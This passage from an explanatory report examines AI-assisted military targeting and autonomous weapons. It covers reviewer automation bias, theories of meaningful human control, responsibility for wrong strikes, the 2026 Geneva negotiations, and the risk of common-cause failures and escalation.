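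Maven can also reduce the number of people who look at a target. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using the system ran a targeting cell of 20 people that matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000. Far fewer people then have a chance to notice that something is wrong, unless the force assigns some of those it has freed to check the results.

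Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that concern about AI-assisted targeting grew after the strike on the school in Minab, which Iran says killed at least 168 people. GZERO Media notes there was no evidence that anyone used AI to select the school. The building had once been part of a military base. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI said that if nobody had updated the intelligence, the error was ultimately human.

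A careful reviewer who checks a target against the same outdated records used to select it will approve it, whether or not AI was involved. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the area is more likely to expose the mistake.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence is most encouraging for training, but no experiment has isolated its effect on target review. The West Point cadets, who are taught about both military decisions and AI, did better than civilians. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction could backfire, since people with a moderate background switched to the AI's answer most often. A course would need to show students how a particular system fails, because a general talk about AI might only make them more confident. Warning people that the machine makes mistakes may not be enough either. The Australian trainees were warned,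 and they seem to have ignored the correct labels as well as the wrong ones.

Explanations have mixed effects. The Israeli participants became more willing to approve the system's recommendations when they received more information. The researchers interpret this as more thoughtful evaluation, but more approvals are an improvement only if the additional ones are mainly for correct targets. Romeo and Conti found in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

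The same review found that the most effective designs make people assess an output critically and verify it independently. An army could require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, or to find one piece of evidence that the machine did not use. The Cove proposes that a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on information "independent of the AI", and that a second authority approve the riskier strikes. No published trial has tested these proposals. The arithmetic is a reason to prefer the legal officer's question, because that question can reveal errors that the machine's file does not show.

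A forced delay is simple to build into software, but no published military trial seems to have tested one. A five-minute delay helps only if the reviewer has something to examine and is free to examine it. If a commander expects 180 approvals an hour, reviewers will probably open 15 files at once and wait for the delay to end. A forced delay also suits planned strikes better than air defence.

Planted test cases would measure how often reviewers catch wrong targets. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and supervisors record who notices. A targeting system could mix invented wrong targets into the real list and delete each one after the review, before anyone could attack it. If a reviewer caught 50 out of 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between 40 and 60 per cent. With 10 out of 20, the range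 would widen to about 27 to 73 per cent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases known to be wrong, but there seem to be no published results for target reviewers. These cases would have to resemble real errors, including convincing but false files. They would also make wrong targets more common, which might itself keep reviewers alert.

Reviewers must be free to act on the mistakes they notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding a machine should not harm a reviewer's career, particularly where managers judge staff by how many cases they process. An officer who rejects 30 targets in a shift should not have to explain low output while a colleague who approved everything receives praise.

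### When a person and a machine do better together

A machine and a reviewer who misses half its errors can still choose targets more accurately than people working alone. In the worked example, 5.3 per cent of the targets such a reviewer approved were wrong, which is an improvement if analysts without a machine would have been wrong 8 per cent of the time. The combination works best when the person and the machine make different mistakes. For example, software might notice a small vehicle in thousands of images, and an analyst might know that the local fire brigade uses that model. The crew of the USS Vincennes might not have shot down an airliner if they had heeded their computer's accurate data.

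People do not always improve on a machine's accuracy, however. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI was 85 per cent accurate. Those with more reason to worry about how others saw them followed its advice less often and were right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for the other group. When they replaced the AI's advice with their own answers, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice.

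Unlike in that task, a reviewer who can only approve or reject targets cannot add a wrong one to the list. A mistaken rejection spares a lawful target that may go on to kill the army's soldiers, while a mistaken approval may kill a family. The danger is that commanders who count on the review will accept a less accurate list than they otherwise would.

A lower error rate can also come with more wrong attacks. Suppose analysts without a machine would have proposed 100 targets, eight of them wrong. With the machine, the army approves 950, of which 50 are wrong. The error rate is a third lower, but there are about six times as many wrong attacks. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that even lawful attacks become a problem at this scale. Armies have often struck less than the law allows, partly because they could not find enough targets, and a system that proposes 50 a day removes that restraint.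 One remedy they discuss is to presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems.

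## When does approval amount to meaningful human control?

Approval gives a person control only if they can foresee what the weapon will attack and are free to refuse. The main dispute is whether a commander can meet this condition once, at activation, or whether someone must be able to judge each strike. States have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to work out an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

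### The origin of the phrase

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had promised to keep its weapons under human control. In a briefing on that policy, the group asked ministers to explain what the promise meant and to require meaningful control over every individual attack.

Richard Moyes, who ran the group, later explained the word "meaningful" through two situations that he expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. The word therefore excludes approval without understanding, but it does not specify how much understanding is enough.

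The term "individual attack" is just as open to interpretation. Treaty law defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and sets no limit on how long one attack may last or how many objects it may include. A military can therefore reduce the number of approvals it needs by defining an attack more broadly. An air force, for example, can treat a raid by 20 aircraft as a single attack.

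### A two-hour search for armoured vehicles

A single case makes the main theories easier to compare. A commander activates a munition against "armoured vehicles" in an area of 20 square kilometres for two hours. According to that morning's reports, only an enemy armoured company is there. The munition carries four small guided warheads and releases one at each vehicle whose shape and heat match its target profile. During the second hour, an armoured ambulance drives in to collect wounded soldiers, and the crew of a damaged tank climbs out to surrender. The law of war protects both the ambulance and the crew, but the munition checks only a vehicle's shape and heat, which a red cross or raised hands do not change.

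The munition is autonomous under the working definition that the UN expert group in Geneva adopted in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, the expert group's chair distinguished a class of targets from a specific group of targets, much as the US directive does.

### Does the weapon respond to the right reasons?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known philosophical account in their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. It turns this theory into two conditions for machines.

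Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the presence of an ambulance is a reason not to fire, it must affect whether the system fires. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

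The munition by itself fails the tracking condition, because it would attack the ambulance as readily as a troop carrier. But the condition applies to the people and procedures around a weapon as well as to its software. The whole arrangement could meet the condition if medical units had agreed to stay out of the area, or if an operator could recognise the ambulance on video and cancel the strike. A commander may meet the tracing condition by understanding that the seeker cannot tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, but not by knowing only that the munition "attacks armoured vehicles".

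On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Someone who approves each strike after looking at a blurred picture for five seconds may have less control than the designers and crew of an interceptor that fires by itself. The account is weak because it sets no threshold. Every weapon responds to some reasons and not others, so a commander and a critic can apply the same two conditions to the same munition and disagree about whether it responds well enough.

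### What the person is there to do

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the purpose of human involvement and give the person three roles. The person should act as a fail-safe, able to prevent a malfunction or mistaken identification from causing unlawful harm. The person should also be someone the law can hold responsible. Finally, they argue that a moral agent should make decisions that affect people's lives, because a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life.

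If the munition has lost its link, nobody can act as a fail-safe and stop the attack when the ambulance arrives. Legal accountability is also in doubt, because a court could not fairly convict the commander who gave the order if he had no way of foreseeing the ambulance. The third role, exercising moral judgement over the killing, is the hardest to assess. The commander decided that enemy crews in the area could die, but never considered the crew that is surrendering. An artillery officer who shells a wood does not consider each soldier in it either, so anyone who thinks the munition fails this test has to explain why the shelling passes it, or condemn both.

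Amoroso and Tamburrini think the required level of human control should depend on the weapon. Their five-level scale runs from a person choosing each target to a machine attacking on the basis of goals set at activation. They would require the highest levels of human control by default and let states agree on exceptions, such as supervised weapons that only defend against incoming missiles and other objects. The commander's munition would be a poor candidate for an exception because it is at the lowest level of control and is used to attack rather than defend.

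The table gives the likely result for the munition in different conditions.

| Account | Operator has video and can cancel | No link, but others have agreed to stay out | No link, and anyone may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if the operator really judges each strike | Depends on whether two hours of strikes count as one attack | Fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the operator can recognise protected vehicles in time | May pass if the commander understands the weapon, though surrender remains a problem | Fails the tracking condition |
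| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Has a fail-safe, but still needs an agreed exception | No fail-safe | No fail-safe, and responsibility is doubtful |

### The case for approval at activation

Commanders have always used weapons whose exact effects they could not foresee. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes almost two hours to reach a target 1,600 kilometres away, and a bus may stop beside the target in that time, but the missile is still considered to be under human control. In their 2015 primer on meaningful human control, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned against defining it so strictly that armies have hardly ever had it. Such a definition would make much of ordinary warfare unacceptable without identifying what is new about autonomous weapons.

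The law also judges commanders by what they could expect rather than by what happened. In 1948 a US military court at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during a retreat. The Soviet advance he feared never came, but he had honestly believed, on the information he had, that the destruction was necessary. A member of Singapore's delegation made a similar point to the expert group in September, arguing that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

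Activation is also when a commander is most likely to have time, staff and legal advice. Singapore's delegation objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because air defence leaves no time for this. Israel's delegation argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Canada's delegation similarly held that control can be direct or indirect and can come before or during an attack.

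On this view, responsibility does not weaken, because the commander remains answerable for choosing the weapon, the area and the two-hour period. A later approval by a tired operator with poor information about the situation might be little more than a formality.

### The case for judging each strike

A commander who fires a cruise missile has chosen a specific building and is uncertain only about who will be nearby, whereas the commander who launches the munition has chosen only a category of vehicle. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and both depend on which vehicle the munition hits.

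An average of expected civilian deaths per strike can hide a strike that a commander would probably refuse. If an area holds 20 enemy vehicles, for example, nineteen might stand in open fields while one has broken down against the wall of a clinic with ten patients inside. If striking that vehicle would kill all ten patients and the other strikes would kill no civilians, the average is half a civilian death per strike. A commander might accept that average for destroying a tank, but would probably refuse to kill ten patients to destroy a vehicle that cannot move.

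Circumstances can also change after a commander approves an attack. Additional Protocol I requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection. Defenders of approval at activation can reply that nothing "becomes apparent" to a commander who has no link to the weapon. But the commander chose a weapon that would leave nobody able to find out, and if that choice removed the duty, armies could avoid the duty by buying weapons without communications links.

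The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. In the September debate, the ICRC's delegate agreed that it does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A commander can control the effects at activation if it makes no legal difference which member of the target class the weapon hits, as with missiles flying towards a ship at sea. The ICRC's test that every possible strike be lawful is much harder to meet when the class is "armoured vehicles", except perhaps in an empty desert.

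### The limits that the ICRC proposes

Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For the rest, it recommends limits on the type of target, area, duration and scale of use, including the number of engagements. It also recommends keeping them away from civilians and requiring supervision that allows a person to intervene in time.

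Limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Imagine that protected armoured vehicles appear at random, at an average rate of *λ* per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one appears in an area *A* during a time *T* is

1 − e^(−*λAT*).

If *λ* is 0.0025 (one vehicle per hour in every 400 square kilometres), the chance is about 9.5 per cent for the commander's 20 square kilometres and two hours. Halving both the area and the time reduces it to about 2.5 per cent. Limiting the number of engagements does not change that chance, but it caps the damage, since a munition with one warhead can make only one wrong strike.

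The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding to the Geneva text a ban on weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

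The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a bus that has carried troops, these cannot return to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

The munition would satisfy the ban on targeting people, because its profile describes vehicles, even though its strikes would kill their crews. The order to attack "armoured vehicles" is more doubtful, because armoured ambulances and UN peacekeepers' armoured carriers are not military objectives by nature. The commander would therefore need a narrower profile, perhaps limited to a particular model of tank, but even that would not protect the surrendering crew beside their tank.

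The ICRC's limits identify what a commander must restrict, but its delegate pointed out in September that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration. This makes them easier for armed forces to accept, but nobody can determine from the text whether a duration of two hours is too long.

### The US case for a flexible standard

The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" sets no numerical threshold, which the United States regards as an advantage. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, it explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgement here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A person who takes over aiming a ship's gun may have more control over the gun but be less likely to hit an incoming missile.

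A United States submission to the UN explains the American definition of autonomous weapons similarly. It focuses on whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, and avoids technical criteria that new technology might make obsolete. For the munition, this approach would mean examining the commander's training, the test results and the rules of engagement. If they showed that the munition reliably does what the commander intends in that kind of area, approval at activation could be enough.

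In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It also argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that suitable autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

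The claim about civilians is easier to support when a weapon guides itself to a target a person has chosen than when it chooses the target itself. The United States would need separate evidence for the second case. Two officials could also interpret "appropriate" differently and reach opposite conclusions about the commander's munition.

### Command in place of control

Some writers would replace "control" with "command". In military usage, command is the authority to direct forces and the responsibility that comes with it, and a commander can exercise it without operating anything directly. Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher who works on military technology, developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She proposed an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide.

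For the munition, such a directive might record that the commander authorises strikes on one enemy company, requires the search to end if the company leaves, and forbids strikes within 300 metres of the clinic. It would also record who gave advice and what the commander knew about the seeker's weaknesses. Writing the directive prompts careful thought while there is time for it and gives investigators a document to examine.

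The medical comparison is limited, however, because a patient's directive mainly governs what happens to the patient, who accepts the risk that circumstances will change, while the people in the ambulance have not accepted that risk. "Command" also describes the commander's position better than the weapon's behaviour, so an army could have a faultless chain of command and still use a munition that nobody understands. The change of wording helps only if the directive must contain limits that the weapon can follow.

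### Who answers for a wrong strike?

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody deserved the blame. The programmers might have warned of its limits, the commander might not have been able to predict its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such a weapon is wrong if fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths.

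Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, described a different danger in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that it had received the command to close. The operators believed it was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

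An approval requirement can make the commander such a person. If the munition destroys the ambulance, investigators will find the commander's name on the order, whether or not the commander could have prevented the strike. The cause of the strike determines who could have prevented it.

| Cause of the wrong strike | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The target profile cannot exclude ambulances, and the manual does not mention this | Designers, testers and the officials who approved the weapon |
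| A known report about an ambulance route never reached the commander | Intelligence staff |
| The ambulance arrived in the second hour, after the link had failed | The commander, by choosing a shorter search or a different weapon |
| An operator saw the red cross on video and had time to cancel | The operator |

One reply, drawn from military tradition, is that commanders accept responsibility for much that they do not personally control. A ship's captain is held responsible for a collision even if it happens while the captain is asleep. This is fair because captains can set standards, demand training and refuse to sail. By the same reasoning, a commander who does not understand the munition should refuse to activate it, and one who activates it anyway has made a blameworthy decision well before any strike.

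Criminal law only partly supports this reply. The doctrine of command responsibility makes military superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply to it directly. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander with launching an unlawful attack, which generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime, even if it kills 12 people. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that these obstacles would leave many victims without justice.

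Part of the responsibility gap also exists for ordinary weapons, whose users escape punishment for honest mistakes. States can still be responsible when no individual is guilty, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that they pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons under a system of "war torts". Compensation would help victims, give governments a reason to buy safer weapons, and reduce the pressure to find a culpable officer. Blaming the approver is fair only if they understand the weapon, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires, and have a real power to refuse.

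### What the Geneva expert group agreed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It is a December 2025 draft from the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism.

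The commander's munition could have met much of what this draft required. It was limited to a class of target, an area, a set time and at most four engagements. If it destroyed itself after two hours, it might not have needed a link, because the draft called for deactivation "and/or" self-destruction. It would have been harder to meet the requirement that the people responsible be able to anticipate and control its effects.

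By the last session, which ended in September 2026, delegations disagreed about the order of the words "judgement" and "control". Israel welcomed a change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", because the older phrase could suggest continuous control over the weapon. The British delegation also supported the change and described human mechanisms as one part of a wider set of controls. Bangladesh warned that indirect control should not reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, while Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations.

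In a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026), but they adopted a weaker one. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that it lost references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting, the two countries also removed a provision that people review targets identified by AI before an attack.

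These deletions matter for approval at activation because a commander can foresee what a munition will do only if it behaves predictably. A text that keeps "control" but drops predictability therefore omits one of the conditions for control. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, nevertheless called the agreed elements a "monumental result" when he presented them at the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate found the text well below expectations but a solid basis for negotiations. Türkiye had already stated for the record that it reads the references to control as creating no new legal standard and no duty of constant control.

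### The November Review Conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States instead proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient.

Campaigners give different figures for support because they count different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its members. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. Edwards reports that the same campaign counts 130 supporters worldwide, against about a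 dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Under the consensus rule, one opponent can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

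The parties approved that version on 21 November. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide its legal force only after the drafting is finished. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

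| State or group | Position on new binding rules | Position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Austria and the six other sponsors | Want a binding protocol | Austria says people must always remain in control |
| United States | Prefers a non-binding instrument | Appropriate human judgement, with no fixed level |
| Russia | Sees no need for new restrictions | Control is important, but each state should choose its methods |
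| Türkiye | Opposes using the group's work as a basis for a treaty | No constant direct control |
| China | Supports developing rules by consensus | Weapons should remain under human control |

Two years of drafting could still produce something useful, because the group now has an agreed definition and a list of measures. But the states that removed "predictable" and "reliable" in September can block those words again. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would bind only the states that joined, and they would still need a way to check compliance.

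### What Washington and Beijing said after their summit

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

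A narrower but firmer understanding dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 statements cover far more weapons, but neither government has explained what "involved" or "under human control" would require of a commander.

The United States and China could each accept approval at activation without contradicting their stated positions. A commander who sets the munition's target, area and time is involved in the decision in the American sense. China's position is harder to apply. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva group, China described acceptable autonomous weapons as always under human control, meaning in part that people can suspend them at any time. It called weapons "unacceptable" only if they combined several features, including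 no human intervention during the entire process and no means of stopping them. A munition that has lost its link fits neither description. It is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it also lacks one of the features of an unacceptable weapon, because a person decided what it should look for, where and for how long.

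## Could these safeguards prevent a catastrophic failure, and would rivals keep them?

Safeguards can make a catastrophic failure less likely and can stop some failures while they are still small, but nobody can show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Rival states have good reason to keep the safeguards that protect their own forces. They are more likely to drop those that slow a response, especially as neither side can easily check what the other has kept.

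A catastrophe could happen in two ways. A single flaw could make many weapons attack the wrong objects at about the same time. Or the automated weapons of two opponents could respond to each other so quickly that a small clash becomes a large one before people can intervene.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Suppose an army activates 1,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrong attack. If they fail independently, the army should expect one wrong attack on average. If they instead share a software flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making them all fail together, the average is still one, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

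| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A common-cause failure of this kind gives little warning. If failures were independent, 100 operations of this size would produce about 100 wrong attacks, which investigators could study. The shared flaw has a 90 per cent chance of producing none in the same 100 operations. Tests can also miss such a flaw, because the 3/*n* bound does not cover flaws that appear only in conditions the testers left out.

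Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives an example from crewed aircraft. When eight US F-22 fighters first flew to the western Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Scharre thinks people are less prone to mass failure than autonomous weapons, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. This protection is weaker if the soldiers all learned the same habits, as the Patriot crews did when the US Army taught them to trust their system.

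An army could also give half its drones different software. If each version had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing control of the entire fleet would fall to one in a million. The chance of losing control of at least half the fleet would roughly double, to 2 in 1,000. But independence is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two recognition models trained on the same photographs of howitzers might also make the same mistakes.

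### How much harm happens before the weapons stop

Let *r* be the number of wrong attacks per minute across a fleet, and *t* the minutes between the first wrong attack and the moment a stop order takes effect. Until the ammunition runs out, the number of wrong attacks is

*r* × *t*.

Suppose each drone in a fleet carries four missiles and fires one every ten minutes, and a shared flaw makes every attack wrong.

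| Delay before the stop order takes effect | 10 drones (1 attack a minute) | 200 drones (20 attacks a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3 | 60 |
| 12 minutes | 12 | 240 |
| No order arrives | 40 | 800 |

Sending the order may be the shortest part of the delay. A report of the first wrong attack might take six minutes to reach headquarters. Staff might then need four minutes to realise that the software is at fault and two to get the order to every drone, for a total delay of 12 minutes.

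Halving the rate of attack reduces the harm as much as halving the delay, and it works even if nobody notices the flaw. An army could also send 20 drones first and check what they hit before launching the other 180. A flaw that appeared immediately could then cause at most 80 wrong attacks. This precaution fails if the first 20 never meet the conditions that trigger the flaw, or if nobody can find out what they hit.

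A weapon's design also limits the harm a failure can cause. Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. The US HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, so a faulty sensor has little time to find anything else. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one object. A reusable drone with several missiles could search for longer still and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

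Requiring a person to approve each shot can keep one wrong attack from leading to another. The US C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire area, but an operator must still confirm each target. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, though the operator can play that role only if they would notice that something was wrong.

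### Are serious accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure causes the next before anyone has time to respond. Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from the system's structure.

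His main example was the Three Mile Island reactor accident. In Scharre's summary, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

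Perrow also thought that a safety device could cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added late in the design as a precaution broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the crews of US aircraft carriers, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), leaders of these organisations put safety first and maintain independent backups, people close to a danger have authority to act, and everyone trains constantly and learns from near misses.

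The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is strong evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the 40 years after it started the programme, it lost one, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such standards to autonomous weapons. Submariners are a small, highly trained community, while an army may hand thousands of drones to new recruits.

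*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) also finds high-reliability research of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are too narrow for military software, and looks for the causes of accidents in how armed forces buy and develop it. For example, even a perfectly disciplined drone crew cannot correct a recognition error that entered the software two years earlier.

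Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's theory and the high-reliability theory on US nuclear weapons. He compared each theory's predictions with formerly classified records, which revealed many close calls. In *Limits of safety*, he argues that the danger arises because extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and people with interests to protect learn too little from accidents.

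One of Sagan's cases is the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The Air Force kept a bomber over the base so that, if communications failed, its crew could report whether the base's missile-warning radar was still intact. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the base and one had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it at the same moment, and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

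The record does not settle the argument, because a near miss shows both that something failed and that something else worked. High-reliability theorists can point out that no accidental nuclear war has happened. But luck and individual good sense also played a part in Sagan's cases, so it is doubtful that the safeguards deserve all the credit.

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and adds that an enemy will search for the unexpected interactions that reactor operators meet only by chance. The theories differ on what to expect from adding a safeguard, such as a second recognition program that must agree before a drone attacks.

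| Author or theory | Expected effect of another safeguard | What this suggests for a drone fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | It may add interactions that nobody understands | Simplify the weapon, slow it down or give up its most dangerous uses |
| High-reliability theory | It helps if it is independent and people maintain it well | Add backups, train crews and study near misses |
| Sagan | It may share a hidden weakness with existing safeguards | Find out what the safeguards have in common |
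| Scharre | It reduces the risk but cannot eliminate it | Limit the damage, and keep a person between attacks where possible |

All four would favour a simple mechanical limit, such as a drone that can carry only one small warhead, because it adds no new interactions. They would disagree more about the second recognition program, which could catch errors but also make crews overconfident.

### When automated forces react to each other

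Stock markets have shown how quickly competing programs can affect one another. On 6 May 2010 the main US share index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Analysts still dispute the cause, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. US exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast. In a war, no one has the authority to halt both sides, and Scharre warns of a "flash war" that escalates out of human control.

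In a simple model of a clash, side A's weapons make an average of *a* attacks in reply to each attack on them, and side B's make an average of *b*. Each round of reply and counter-reply then multiplies the number of attacks by *ab*. If *ab* is below 1, the exchange tends to die out. If it is above 1, the exchange tends to grow until weapons or targets run out.

Suppose a drone of side A fires by mistake and both sides average 1.5 replies per attack. After ten rounds of replies there will have been about 171 attacks. If each round takes three seconds, this will take half a minute, which is too short for most commanders to learn about it. If side A limits itself to 0.5 replies per attack, the product of the two averages, *ab*, falls to 0.75 and the exchange ends after about ten attacks on average. One side can therefore prevent runaway growth without the other's agreement, but it must leave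 many attacks unanswered.

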